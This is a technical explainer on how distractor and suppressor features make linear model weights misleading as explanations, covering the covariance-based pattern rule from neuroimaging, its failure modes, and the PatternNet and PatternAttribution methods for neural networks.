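# Explaining linear models when distractor features are present: how well signal-direction methods work

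## Signal, distractor, filter and pattern

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a fixed number, called its weight, and adding up the products. Such models are common in medicine and brain research, and larger machine-learning systems contain them. Because anyone can look up the weights, many people treat a linear model as its own explanation. They assume that the further an input's weight is from zero, the more the input has to do with the predicted quantity.

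That reading can be badly wrong. Real inputs usually contain variation unrelated to the predicted quantity, and a good model needs some of its weights only to cancel that variation. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a surgeon deciding where to cut. A surgeon who trusted the weights of a classifier trained on brain recordings might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. The same weights would work well for a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode a patient's mental state accurately. Researchers have since looked for ways to recover the direction in which the inputs carry the information, which is what the surgeon needs. They began with linear models and went on to deep neural networks, whose layers consist largely of linear operations.

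### Basic terms

The inputs of a model are its *features*. For one sample (a patient, say, or one second of a brain recording) they form a list of numbers x = (x1, x2, …), and a linear model computes

y = w·x = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …

where w is the list of weights. Most models also add a constant, which plays no part in what follows. A list of numbers is a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per feature, so w has a direction as well as a length. The quantity that the model should predict is the *target*. In the main example below the output equals the target exactly, and the letter y can stand for both.

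*Covariance* measures whether two quantities vary together. It is the average, over all samples, of the product of the two quantities' differences from their means. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its *variance*. Dividing a covariance by the square roots of the two variances gives the *correlation*, which lies between −1 and 1. Two quantities are statistically *independent* if the value of one gives no information about the other, which is a stronger condition than zero covariance.

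*Feature attribution* means giving each feature a score for its contribution to, or importance for, a model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the predominant approach in explainable AI and distinguishes global methods from local ones. If a model predicts which patients in critical care will die, a global method gives age one score for the whole model, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. The simplest global attribution for a linear model is its weight vector. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, gives the same numbers.

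Whether those numbers measure importance depends on how the data were generated. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, write the input as the sum of a task-related part, structured variation unrelated to the task, and random noise. The task-related part is the *signal*, which varies with the quantity the model predicts. It is the product of the *signal value*, a single number that gives the amount of signal in a sample, and the *pattern*, or encoding direction. The pattern is a vector a that gives the direction in which the input changes when the signal value changes. A *distractor* is variation that is unrelated to the predicted quantity but overlaps with the signal in some features, as when a heartbeat masks brain activity at an electrode. The weight vector w is called the *filter*, or decoding direction, because it extracts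 the output from the input.

Haufe and colleagues assign the pattern a to a forward model, which expresses the measured data as a function of hidden quantities, and the filter w to a backward model, which computes the hidden quantities from the data. The two vectors generally need not be similar. To recover the signal value exactly, a filter must satisfy w·a = 1, so that one unit of signal adds one unit to the output, and w·d = 0 for the direction d of every distractor, so that distractors add nothing. If the pattern were used as the filter, with w = k·a for some number k, then w·d would equal k times a·d, which is zero only if the distractor is perpendicular to the signal. Usually it is not, so the filter must point in a different direction from the pattern.

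### Two features and one distractor

The smallest case that shows all of this has two features. In Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, the data follow the rule

x = a_s·y + a_d·ε, with a_s = (1, 0) and a_d = (1, 1).

Here a_s is the pattern, a_d is the direction of the distractor, and ε is the amount of distractor in a sample. In the original, y lies between −1 and 1 and ε has an arbitrary mean and variance. Taking both as independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) keeps the arithmetic short and leaves the geometry alone. Feature by feature, the rule reads

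x1 = y + ε
x2 = ε.

The filter w = (1, −1) gives x1 − x2 = y + ε − ε = y, with no error. A sample with y = 0.5 and ε = 1.2 has the features (1.7, 1.2), and one with y = 0.5 and ε = −0.8 has the features (−0.3, −0.8). The difference is 0.5 both times. No other filter does this for every sample, because w·a_s = 1 fixes w1 at 1 and w·a_d = 0 then fixes w2 at −1. Training leads to the same place. The mean squared error of a filter on these data is

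(1 − w·a_s)² + (w·a_d)²,

and (1, −1) is the only vector that makes both terms zero.

The second feature contains only ε, which is independent of y, so its covariance with y is zero. The best prediction of y from x2 alone is the mean of y, and its error is the full variance of y, which is 1. The best linear prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, with an error of 0.5. With both features the error is 0. Adding x2, which is useless for predicting y on its own, thus removes all the remaining error, and its weight is exactly as large as that of x1, which contains the signal. The pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that y is present only in x1, whereas treating the size of the weights as importance would suggest that y is equally present in both features.

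Features like x2 are called *suppressor variables*. They have no statistical association with the target but still improve the prediction, because they help cancel a distractor in another feature. Here the distractor is the variation ε, which is present in both features, and the suppressor is the feature x2. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, cite uses of the term "suppressor" from 1941 onwards and note that the definitions partly contradict one another. Their own definition is broader than the one used here and can include features that carry information about the target.

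In their example of a suppressor, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. In the simplified model, the reading is 85, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus noise. A breakfast of 100 units therefore raises the reading as much as diabetes does. A model that predicts diabetes from both the reading and the carbohydrate intake has to subtract the effect of breakfast, so carbohydrate intake counts as evidence against diabetes, even though one breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient is diabetic in this example. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes suppressors from confounders, which are variables that influence both the target and another feature. Unlike a suppressor, a confounder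 is associated with the target, and a model that relies on one (a watermark that happens to accompany one class of images, for instance) may fail on new data without it.

### Turning the distractor

The weights are equal in magnitude only because the distractor direction is (1, 1). If the signal stays the same and the distractor direction is a_d = (p, q), the two conditions give w = (1, −p/q). The filter therefore changes with the distractor's direction, while the pattern remains (1, 0).

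| Distractor direction a_d | x1 | x2 | Filter w | Angle between w and the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | y + 2ε | ε | (1, −2) | 63° |
| (1, 1) | y + ε | ε | (1, −1) | 45° |
| (0, 1) | y | ε | (1, 0) | 0° |
| (−1, 1) | y − ε | ε | (1, 1) | 45° |

In the top row, the uninformative feature has twice the weight of the informative one. In the bottom row, its weight is positive, so a negative weight does not reliably identify a suppressor either. The filter and pattern agree only when the distractor is perpendicular to the signal and does not affect x1. As the distractor turns towards (1, 0), the weight on x2 grows without limit. At (1, 0), no filter works because the signal and distractor lie along the same line.

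If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal moves from x1 to x2 instead, so that x1 = ε and x2 = y + ε, the filter becomes (−1, 1). All the information about y has moved to the other feature, but the weights have only swapped signs. For any other signal direction off the distractor's line, the filter still lies along the same line, though its length may change. This holds only with two features, where a single distractor leaves one perpendicular line for the filter. Kindermans and colleagues draw a conclusion that does not depend on this restriction, which is that the weight vector alone is not enough to find the signal direction and one has to learn it from data. The usual method, the covariance rule, estimates the direction from the covariance between the features and the model's output.

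### Noise without a direction

Sometimes the weights do point the right way. Remove the distractor and add to each feature its own independent noise, with the same variance σ² in both. No feature now contains anything that could cancel the noise in another, and the mean squared error of a filter becomes

(1 − w·a_s)² + σ²·|w|²,

where |w| is the length of w. The noise term depends only on the length of the filter and acts as a penalty on long ones, much like the penalty that statisticians add on purpose under the name of L2 regularisation. Among all filters with the same value of w·a_s, the shortest is the one along a_s. The best filter therefore has the direction of the pattern, and working out its length gives w = a_s/(|a_s|² + σ²). For a_s = (1, 0) and σ² = 1 that is (0.5, 0), with no weight on the uninformative feature. For a signal present in both features, with a_s = (2, 1), it is (1/3,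 1/6), again in the proportion two to one. The filter is shorter than the pattern, but the direction is the same, and here someone who reads the weights as importance makes no mistake about which features contain the signal or in what proportion.

Real data tend to fall in between. If the features contain both the distractor along (1, 1) and independent noise of variance σ², the best filter is proportional to (1 + σ², −1). This is close to (1, −1) when there is little noise and approaches the pattern as the noise grows. At σ² = 1, the suppressor's weight is half the size of the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues derive the general form for a classification problem in which only x1 depends on the class. If the unwanted variation has standard deviations s1 and s2 in the two features and correlation c between them, the ratio of the weights is w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2, which is zero only when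 c is zero. With the variances they use for their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of about 0.79 makes the two weights equal in size.

The same formula explains an example in Haufe and colleagues where the classes differ only in x1, yet the best linear classifier gives x2 a positive weight twice that of x1. The unwanted variation has variance 0.15 in x2 and covariance −0.30 between the features, so the ratio of the weights is 0.30/0.15 = 2. In their sample, the correlation with the class is 0.83 for x1 alone, 0.04 for x2 alone and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

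### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers often require explanations to be faithful, which can mean two things. In the usual sense, given by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. For a linear model, this means showing what the fitted function computes and depends on, and such an explanation is *faithful to the model*. An explanation is *faithful to the data* if it shows which features carry information about the target. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, though their second category is wider and includes attributions that reflect correlations among the features generally. In the two-feature example, if x2 rises by one unit while x1 stays fixed, the output of w = (1, −1) falls by one,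 so an explanation faithful to the model must include x2. But x2 is independent of y, so an explanation faithful to the data must give it no weight. In the terms of Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the set of features that influence the model is {1, 2}, and the set related to the target is {1}. When the distractor ε rises by one unit, as it does in real samples, both features rise together and the output does not change. Across the data, the output is statistically independent of x2, even though it is computed from x2.

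## The covariance rule from brain imaging, 2014, and the conditions it needs

The independence of the output from x2 is easy to measure. In the two-feature example, the output has covariance 1 with x1 and covariance 0 with x2, which are the entries of the pattern (1, 0). The covariance rule calculates each feature's entry by dividing its covariance with the model's output by the variance of the output. Haufe and colleagues published the rule in the journal *NeuroImage* in February 2014, for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings, and neuroscientists now often call it the Haufe transformation. Parra and colleagues had proposed an equivalent regression in 2005, and a 2009 book on natural image statistics contained the same relation for one family of methods. The 2014 paper added a proof for linear models in general.

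### From filter to pattern

Models of brain recordings often extract several quantities at once. Let W be a matrix with one filter in each column, and let ŝ = Wᵀx be the list of outputs. The hat marks them as the model's estimates, which may differ from the true quantities. Haufe and colleagues look for a forward model to go with this backward model:

x = A·ŝ + e

Each column of A is a pattern, and e is the part of the data that the outputs do not explain. All variables have mean zero. The only requirement is that e has zero covariance with every output.

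To find A, multiply both sides by ŝᵀ and average over the samples. On the left this gives the covariances between features and outputs. Because ŝ = Wᵀx, they equal Σ_x·W, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features, a table with the covariance of every pair. On the right, the term with e vanishes because of the requirement, and A·Σ_ŝ remains, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Hence

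A = Σ_x·W·Σ_ŝ⁻¹.

The inverse exists as long as no output is a weighted sum of the others. For a model with a single output ŷ, the formula shrinks to the covariance rule,

a = cov[x, ŷ] / var[ŷ].

In the two-feature example, Σ_x has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The output has variance 1, so dividing by that variance leaves the pattern as (1, 0).

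The formula also shows when people can safely read the weights. If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the weight multiplied by that feature's variance, up to a common factor. The filter and pattern are then zero for the same features, and if the variances are also equal, they point the same way. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

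Other derivations give the same result. Parra and colleagues fitted the features to the outputs by least squares. Kindermans and colleagues looked for a linear estimate of the signal whose remainder does not covary with y, and arrived at the same quotient.

Any linear model can satisfy the requirement on e, so it is not an assumption about the data. For any W, if A is computed from the formula and e is defined as the remainder, e automatically has zero covariance with the outputs. The formula therefore returns a pattern whether the model is trained well or badly. The algebra does not guarantee that e consists of the actual distractors and noise, or that ŝ is the actual signal value.

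### When the rule is exact

For a guarantee of that kind one has to assume something about how the data arise. Suppose they follow x = a_s·y + a_d·ε + n, where n is noise, and suppose that neither ε nor any part of n covaries with y. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

cov[x, y] = a_s·var[y] + a_d·cov[ε, y] + cov[n, y] = a_s·var[y],

and dividing by var[y] leaves a_s. The distractor may be strong or weak and may point in any direction, and further distractors only add further zeros. The proof uses the true y. If the filter extracts y without error, then ŷ = y and the model's output does equally well.

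When y only distinguishes two classes, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. In the earlier two-class example from Haufe and colleagues, the pattern therefore has the direction (1, 0), even though x2 has the larger weight.

The proof requires only that ε and y have zero covariance, not that they are independent. The rule therefore applies more widely, but a zero in the pattern rules out only a linear relation with the target. For example, if y were standard normal and ε were y² − 1, their covariance would still be zero and the rule would still return (1, 0). But x2 would determine the absolute value of y, though not its sign.

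In a finite sample, the estimated covariance of x2 with y also varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of about s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the distractor and N is the number of samples. For s = 1 and N = 100, this is 0.1, which is small compared with the true covariance of 1 for x1. For a distractor ten times as strong, it is 1, and the suppressor x2 can look as informative as the signal feature x1 unless more data are collected.

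### Simulations and brain recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the rule on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal appeared in patches in the lower left and upper left corners, and the distractor in the upper left and upper right, so they overlapped in the upper left. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60%, and noise with random correlations between channels the remaining 30%. On each of 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, they trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to separate two classes. They trained it without a penalty on the weights, with an L1 penalty (on the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero), and with an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares). Then they correlated each filter and each pattern with the true signal pattern.

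The filters reached correlations of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. The patterns computed from these filters reached 0.96 to 0.99. The filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights recurred so reliably across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Testing weights for significance therefore doesn't prevent misreading them, because a weight that cancels a distractor really is different from zero.

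The simplest method, the plain covariance of each channel with the class label, did as well as any. It matched the patterns and needs no classifier. Correlating each channel with the label scored only 0.87. Correlation divides by the channel's standard deviation, which the distractor inflated in the upper left corner, so half of the signal nearly disappeared from the map.

These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The simulation drew the distractor independently of the class label, which guaranteed that the proof's assumption held, and 1,000 samples were plenty for 64 channels.

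For real recordings nobody knows the true pattern, so the evidence is less direct. Haufe and colleagues recorded five minutes of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, from a person sitting with eyes closed in a car with the engine off. From 59 electrodes they extracted five components with strong alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second). A small patch of active brain tissue behaves roughly like a single electrical dipole and produces a smooth voltage map on the scalp, so if a component comes from one such patch, a single dipole should reproduce its pattern closely. Single dipoles reproduced the five patterns with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98, and their locations in motor and visual areas agreed with earlier research on such rhythms. For the filters, the best dipoles reached only 0.27 to 0.56. Haufe and colleagues note that fitting a dipole to a filter makes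 no physical sense, and they did it to show what someone who interprets the weights directly would be doing.

They also used recordings from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, where an electrode measured neural activity while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured the response of the blood supply. The filters had their largest weights in sensible places but looked noisy. The patterns were smooth and followed the known course of the blood response, peaking after about 5 seconds with an undershoot at about 15. This comparison is by eye and is the weakest of the three, but it suggests that the gap between filters and patterns is not limited to EEG, where the skull blurs every source across many electrodes.

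### A distractor that varies with the target

Now drop the assumption that ε is uncorrelated with y. The middle term in the proof survives, and the estimate becomes

a = a_s + a_d·cov[ε, y] / var[y].

The rule adds a share of the distractor's direction to the true pattern. This share is the slope from regressing the distractor ε on the signal value y, which is the average change in ε when y rises by one unit. With several distractors, the rule adds a share of each one's direction.

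In the two-feature example with unit variances, let the correlation between y and ε be 0.5. The estimate is then (1, 0) + 0.5·(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), about 18 degrees away from the true pattern. With a correlation of −0.5 it is (0.5, −0.5), which is 45 degrees off. This is exactly half the filter (1, −1), so the rule returns a scaled copy of the weights it was meant to replace. Negative correlation does more harm here because it shrinks the entry for x1, where the signal is, while adding a false entry for x2. At −0.9 the estimate is (0.1, −0.9), which is almost entirely on the wrong feature, whereas at +0.9 it is (1.9, 0.9), about 25 degrees off. Negative correlations are not rare, since mutually exclusive concepts have them by definition.

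Checking the model's predictions cannot reveal the error, because the filter (1, −1) still extracts y perfectly at every one of these correlations strictly between −1 and 1. The wrong pattern also satisfies w·a = 1, as the right one does, because the error is always a multiple of a_d and w·a_d = 0.

A distractor that correlates only weakly with the target can still have a large covariance with it if the distractor is strong. Suppose y has a standard deviation of 1, x1 = y, and x2 contains only an artefact, such as muscle activity, with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 with y. The covariance of x2 with y is then 0.1·20 = 2, twice that of x1. For this situation in EEG, Haufe and colleagues recommend using correlations instead, which would be 1 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. In their own simulation, however, correlation was the measure that lost half of the signal. Neither measure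 is safe in general, because correlation understates a signal channel that also contains a strong distractor, and covariance overstates a strong distractor that happens to vary a little with the target.

Haufe and colleagues argue that a map that includes a correlated brain process is still correct as a map of statistical dependence, because a process that varies with the target carries information about it. On this view, (1.5, 0.5) is the right answer, because the features do change by those amounts, on average, when y rises by one unit. Whether a correlated distractor should count as signal is a separate dispute. Haufe and colleagues concede that data analysis cannot distinguish a correlation that arises from how the brain works from one produced by the design of the experiment.

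The rule can handle a correlated distractor if someone can measure it, for instance by recording the heartbeat separately. A model that outputs both y and ε has the filters (1, −1) and (0, 1). The matrix form of the rule then returns the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly, for any correlation short of ±1, because the factor Σ_ŝ⁻¹ corrects for the correlation between the two outputs. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) follow the same logic in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, where they predict a person's age or disease from a brain scan. They include known confounders in the forward model and warn that an unobserved one would add its own effect to the map. Most users apply the one-output version of the rule, which has no such correction.

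### What a penalty does to the pattern

The rule can also fail when the distractor is perfectly well behaved. Most models of brain data have far more features than samples, and researchers have to penalise large weights to get usable predictions at all. Ridge regression, the most common form, minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The weights then solve

(Σ_x + λI)·w = cov[x, y],

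where I is the identity matrix. With the original uncorrelated distractor and λ = 1, this reads 3·w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 + 2·w2 = 0, so w = (0.4, −0.2). The penalty has shrunk the weight on x2 more than the weight on x1, and the two no longer cancel the distractor. The output is

ŷ = 0.4·(y + ε) − 0.2·ε = 0.4·y + 0.2·ε.

The output's covariance is 0.6 with x1 and 0.2 with x2, and its variance is 0.2, so the pattern is (3, 1) instead of (1, 0), again about 18 degrees off. The direction is the same as for a correlation of 0.5, and for a similar reason, since the output now contains half as much distractor as signal.

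The covariance with the true target is still (1, 0), so the answer now depends on which of the two goes into the rule. Rearranging the equation for the weights shows by how much:

cov[x, ŷ] = cov[x, y] − λ·w.

Without a penalty, λ is zero and each feature has the same covariance with the output ŷ as with the target y. Ordinary least squares leaves an error y − ŷ that has zero covariance with every feature, because otherwise changing that feature's weight would reduce the squared error further. The patterns computed from the output and the target then differ only in length, because one is divided by var[ŷ] and the other by var[y]. With a penalty, the two covariances differ by exactly λ times the filter. Here that difference is (1, 0) − (0.4, −0.2) = (0.6, 0.2).

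The distractor left in the output does not fully explain the wrong pattern, because the same weights give a correct pattern when equivalent noise in the data replaces the penalty. If we replace the penalty with real, independent noise of variance 1 in each feature, least squares finds the same filter, (0.4, −0.2), and the output contains the same leftover distractor. But the output now also contains noise from both features, which adds 0.4 to its covariance with x1 and −0.2 to its covariance with x2. The totals are 1 and 0, so the pattern has the right direction.

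For a general penalty λ, the filter points along (1 + λ, −1) and the pattern of the output points along (1 + 2λ, λ).

| Penalty λ | Correlation of output with y | Angle between filter and true pattern | Angle between output's pattern and true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 45° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 42° | 5° |
| 1 | 0.89 | 27° | 18° |
| 10 | 0.74 | 5° | 25° |

As the penalty grows, the filter turns towards the true pattern while the pattern of the output turns away from it. Beyond a penalty of about 1.6, the filter is closer in direction to the true pattern than the pattern of the output is. In the limit, the filter has the direction of cov[x, y] and the pattern of the output has the direction of Σ_x·cov[x, y], which is (2, 1) here. Haufe and colleagues derive the same limit for the pattern of a penalised classifier and describe it as the difference between the class means, "smoothed"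 by the covariance of the data.

The damage depends on how the penalty is chosen. Haufe and colleagues used cross-validation, which picks the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, and their patterns stayed above 0.95. In the noise-free example, cross-validation would pick a penalty close to zero. Haufe and colleagues also advise readers to look at a pattern only together with the model's accuracy, since noise left in the output will make noise-related channels appear in the pattern. This advice is sound but imprecise. In the table, an output that correlates at 0.89 with the target, which many researchers would consider a very good result, has a pattern 18 degrees off.

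Haufe and colleagues went further, concluding that regularisation cannot make the weights themselves easier to interpret, because a filter may have few nonzero weights when the signal is present in many channels, or many when it is present in only one. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016) disputes this with an experiment on toy data in which the true pattern was sparse. The conclusion held when the penalty was selected by accuracy alone, but selecting it by both accuracy and interpretability brought the weights closer to the truth. The table above and the filter correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 in the original simulation are consistent with that. Still, tuning the penalty is a roundabout method, since a ridge filter under a heavy penalty approaches cov[x, y], which one can compute directly if the target is available. Haufe and colleagues suggest penalising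 the pattern instead of the filter when one expects the pattern to be sparse. In their simulation this made little difference with 1,000 samples and helped somewhat with fewer.

The equivalence under least squares means, as they acknowledge, that if the target is known and the model is an unpenalised regression, the pattern contains nothing one could not learn by computing each feature's covariance with the target separately. The model improves the prediction but adds nothing to the map. The rule is more useful where the target is unknown, as in the alpha-rhythm recordings, or where the model's output is itself of interest.

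Current users mostly apply the rule to penalised models and compute each feature's covariance with the model's output. *Multilayer meta-matching*, which predicts personal traits from brain connectivity, computes the covariance between each connection and the predictions of a kernel ridge regression. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* does the same with support vector regression, another penalised method, and notes that covariance with predicted age differs from correlation with actual age. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the rule to magnetic recordings of brain activity and keeps only the absolute values, because regularisation and correlated sources can affect the signs. Taking absolute values removes the doubt about signs but doesn't correct the magnitudes, so an entry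 of −0.5 that should have been zero becomes 0.5.

Patterns tend to be more stable than filters. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) compares the two over 13 ridge fits to bone data. The median cosine similarity between fits (1 means the same direction) was 0.956 for the filters and 0.994 for the patterns. The study calls the pattern an association with the fitted score, not a causal effect. Stability helps when averaging maps across patients, but it is poor evidence that a pattern is correct. Multiplying by Σ_x smooths out differences between filters, and a heavy penalty can produce a pattern that is very stable but 25 degrees off.

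### Encoding weights, and accuracy as an alternative

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, extend the warning from decoding models to encoding models. A decoding model predicts a property of the stimulus from brain responses, for example whether the person saw a cat or a dog. An encoding model predicts the response of one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue in an fMRI image, from many properties of the stimulus. They say the weights of an encoding model are also unsafe to interpret, even though it is a forward model, because each weight depends on which other predictors the model contains, unless the predictors are all uncorrelated. A voxel that responds only to faces might receive large weights for predictors that have nothing to do with faces, if together those predictors capture contexts in which faces tend to occur.

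This seems to contradict Haufe and colleagues, who hold that the parameters of forward models are interpretable, but the difference comes from the number of predictors in the regression. An encoding model that predicts one voxel from many stimulus properties has the same form as the two-feature example, so it can give a weight of −1 to a property that has zero covariance with the voxel. The pattern of a one-output model doesn't have this problem because the regression that produces it has a single predictor, the output. When a model has several correlated outputs, the problem returns because the factor Σ_ŝ⁻¹ makes each pattern depend on which other outputs the model has.

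Kriegeskorte and Douglas also illustrate the opposite error, in which a voxel that contains signal gets no weight. If two voxels contain the same signal, an L1 penalty may keep one and set the other's weight to zero, more or less arbitrarily. The covariance rule only partly corrects this. Suppose y has variance 1, both voxels contain y plus independent noise of variance 1, and the model uses only the first voxel. The true pattern has direction (1, 1) and the filter has direction (1, 0), while the covariance rule gives a pattern with direction (2, 1). The rule restores the dropped voxel, but at half the strength of the first, when the two should be equal.

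Their remedy is to interpret only the model's accuracy, not its weights. To make a map, one trains a separate decoder on each small region, often using a "searchlight", a small sphere that moves through the brain one voxel at a time. This gives the right map in the two-feature example, since only x1 predicts anything on its own. A decoder with both features is perfectly accurate, which shows that the pair contains information about y but not which feature contains it. Accuracy also falls when a distractor gets stronger, even if the signal stays the same. With a distractor of standard deviation 3, x1 alone explains only a tenth of the variance of y instead of half, while its covariance with y is still 1. Finally, accuracy has no sign or direction, so it cannot replace the pattern when someone needs a vector.

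Mauri and colleagues raise a more basic objection than correlation or penalties, which is that the covariance rule uses the filter only through the model's output. Any two models with the same output therefore have the same pattern, whatever features they use. If we add a third feature x3 = y to the example, the filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both extract y without error, and both have the pattern (1, 0, 1), although the first doesn't use x3 and the second uses only x3. They call the technique highly misleading for this reason. The pattern is useful to a surgeon who wants to know where the information is, but it doesn't tell an engineer what happens to the model if the sensor for x3 fails. In their own method, Mauri and colleagues first estimate the pattern by regressing the scans on the true target, then compute the filter from the pattern and the noise covariance. For a single target,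 that regression again gives cov[x, y]/var[y].

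## PatternNet and PatternAttribution, 2017 to 2020

A deep neural network consists mostly of small linear models. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In most layers, it then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and passes the result to the next layer. Each neuron's weights can therefore mislead people about where the signal is, just as a single linear model's weights can. Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2017 that a method for explaining deep networks should at least give the right answer for a single linear neuron, and that no existing method could solve the two-feature example. Their own methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, learn a pattern for every neuron from data and combine the patterns layer by layer.

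In a short 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues had already tried the covariance rule on a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, which classified handwritten digits. As they added noise to the images, pixel heat maps that multiplied the gradient by the input got worse, whereas heat maps made from patterns changed much less. But the pattern maps also marked the black areas beside a digit as more important than the digit itself. Nobody could tell whether this was an insight or an error, because the right answer for these images was unknown. The paper ends with a call for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the data is known.

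### Estimating the signal of one neuron

A hidden neuron has no target of its own, so from here on y stands for the neuron's weighted sum w·x before the ReLU, and the neuron's signal is the part of its input that varies with y. A *signal estimator* S estimates the signal in an input x as S(x), and x − S(x) is the estimated distractor. Multiplying each entry of S(x) by its weight gives the attribution, written w⊙S(x). Every estimator below satisfies w·S(x) = y, so the attributions add up to y.

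The simplest choice is the identity estimator, S(x) = x, which treats the whole input as signal. It is equivalent to one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the network's output back through the layers and divides each neuron's share among its inputs. In 2016 Kindermans and colleagues proved that this rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input in networks with only ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values). The filter-based estimator, S(x) = w·y/|w|², assumes that the signal lies along the weights. Kindermans and colleagues argue that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, two popular methods for projecting a neuron's activity back onto the image, implicitly make this assumption. The linear estimator is S(x) = a·y, where a comes from the covariance rule.

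The table shows the results of all three for two earlier samples from the two-feature example, (1.7, 1.2) and (−0.3, −0.8). The samples have the same y = 0.5 and differ only in ε, the amount of distractor.

| Estimator | Estimated signal, ε = 1.2 | Attribution, ε = 1.2 | Attribution, ε = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1.7, 1.2) | (1.7, −1.2) | (−0.3, 0.8) |
| Filter-based | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
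| Linear | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Every attribution adds up to 0.5, so the sum doesn't help choose between them. The identity estimator's attributions vary with the distractor. In the last column, the suppressor x2 gets more than the entire output, and x1, the only feature that contains the signal, gets a negative score. The filter-based estimator's attributions do not depend on ε, but they divide the output equally between the two features. Only the linear estimator recovers the signal.

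Kindermans and colleagues connect these estimators with deep Taylor decomposition, which *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced. That method compares an input with a *root point*, a similar input for which the output is zero, and attributes the output to the differences between the two. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred. For a single neuron, a root point is any x₀ with w·x₀ = 0, and the attribution is w⊙(x − x₀). Choosing a root point therefore means guessing the distractor. In the first sample the right choice is (1.2, 1.2), but every other point with two equal features also satisfies the condition, so PatternAttribution learns the choice from data.

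### A separate pattern for active neurons

A ReLU complicates this. When the weighted sum is negative the ReLU outputs zero whatever the distractor does, so training only has to make the weights cancel the distractors that occur when the neuron is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore allow the signal to have one pattern for positive sums and another for negative ones. Their two-component estimator is

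S(x) = a₊·y if y > 0, and S(x) = a₋·y otherwise.

The pattern for active neurons is

a₊ = (E₊[x·y] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[x·y] − w·E₊[x]·E[y]),

where E₊ is the average over the samples with y > 0 and E is the average over all samples. The denominator is a single number, which scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is the same with averages over the other samples.

For example, let y be standard normal, and let a neuron with weights (1, −1) receive x1 = y when y is positive and x2 = −y when y is negative, with the other input zero. Whenever the neuron is active, all of its input comes from x1. The formula correctly gives a₊ = (1, 0). The linear estimator averages over positive and negative y and gives (0.5, −0.5), so it attributes half of the output to x2, which is always zero when the neuron is active.

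Kindermans and colleagues say that the two-component estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear, and therefore solves the two-feature example. This is true only if the distractor averages zero. The two-component estimator's numerator equals the covariance of x and y among the active samples plus E₊[x]·(E₊[y] − E[y]). The second term adds a multiple of the average input among those samples to the pattern. Changing only the mean of ε in the two-feature example, from 0 to 1, makes the formula give about (1.8, 0.8), 24 degrees away from the true pattern. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the formula with E₊[y] in place of E[y]. That version is the covariance rule restricted to active samples, and it returns (1, 0) for any mean of ε. The difference matters in real networks because inputs that come from ReLUs are never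 negative, so they have positive means unless they are always zero.

### From single neurons to a heat map

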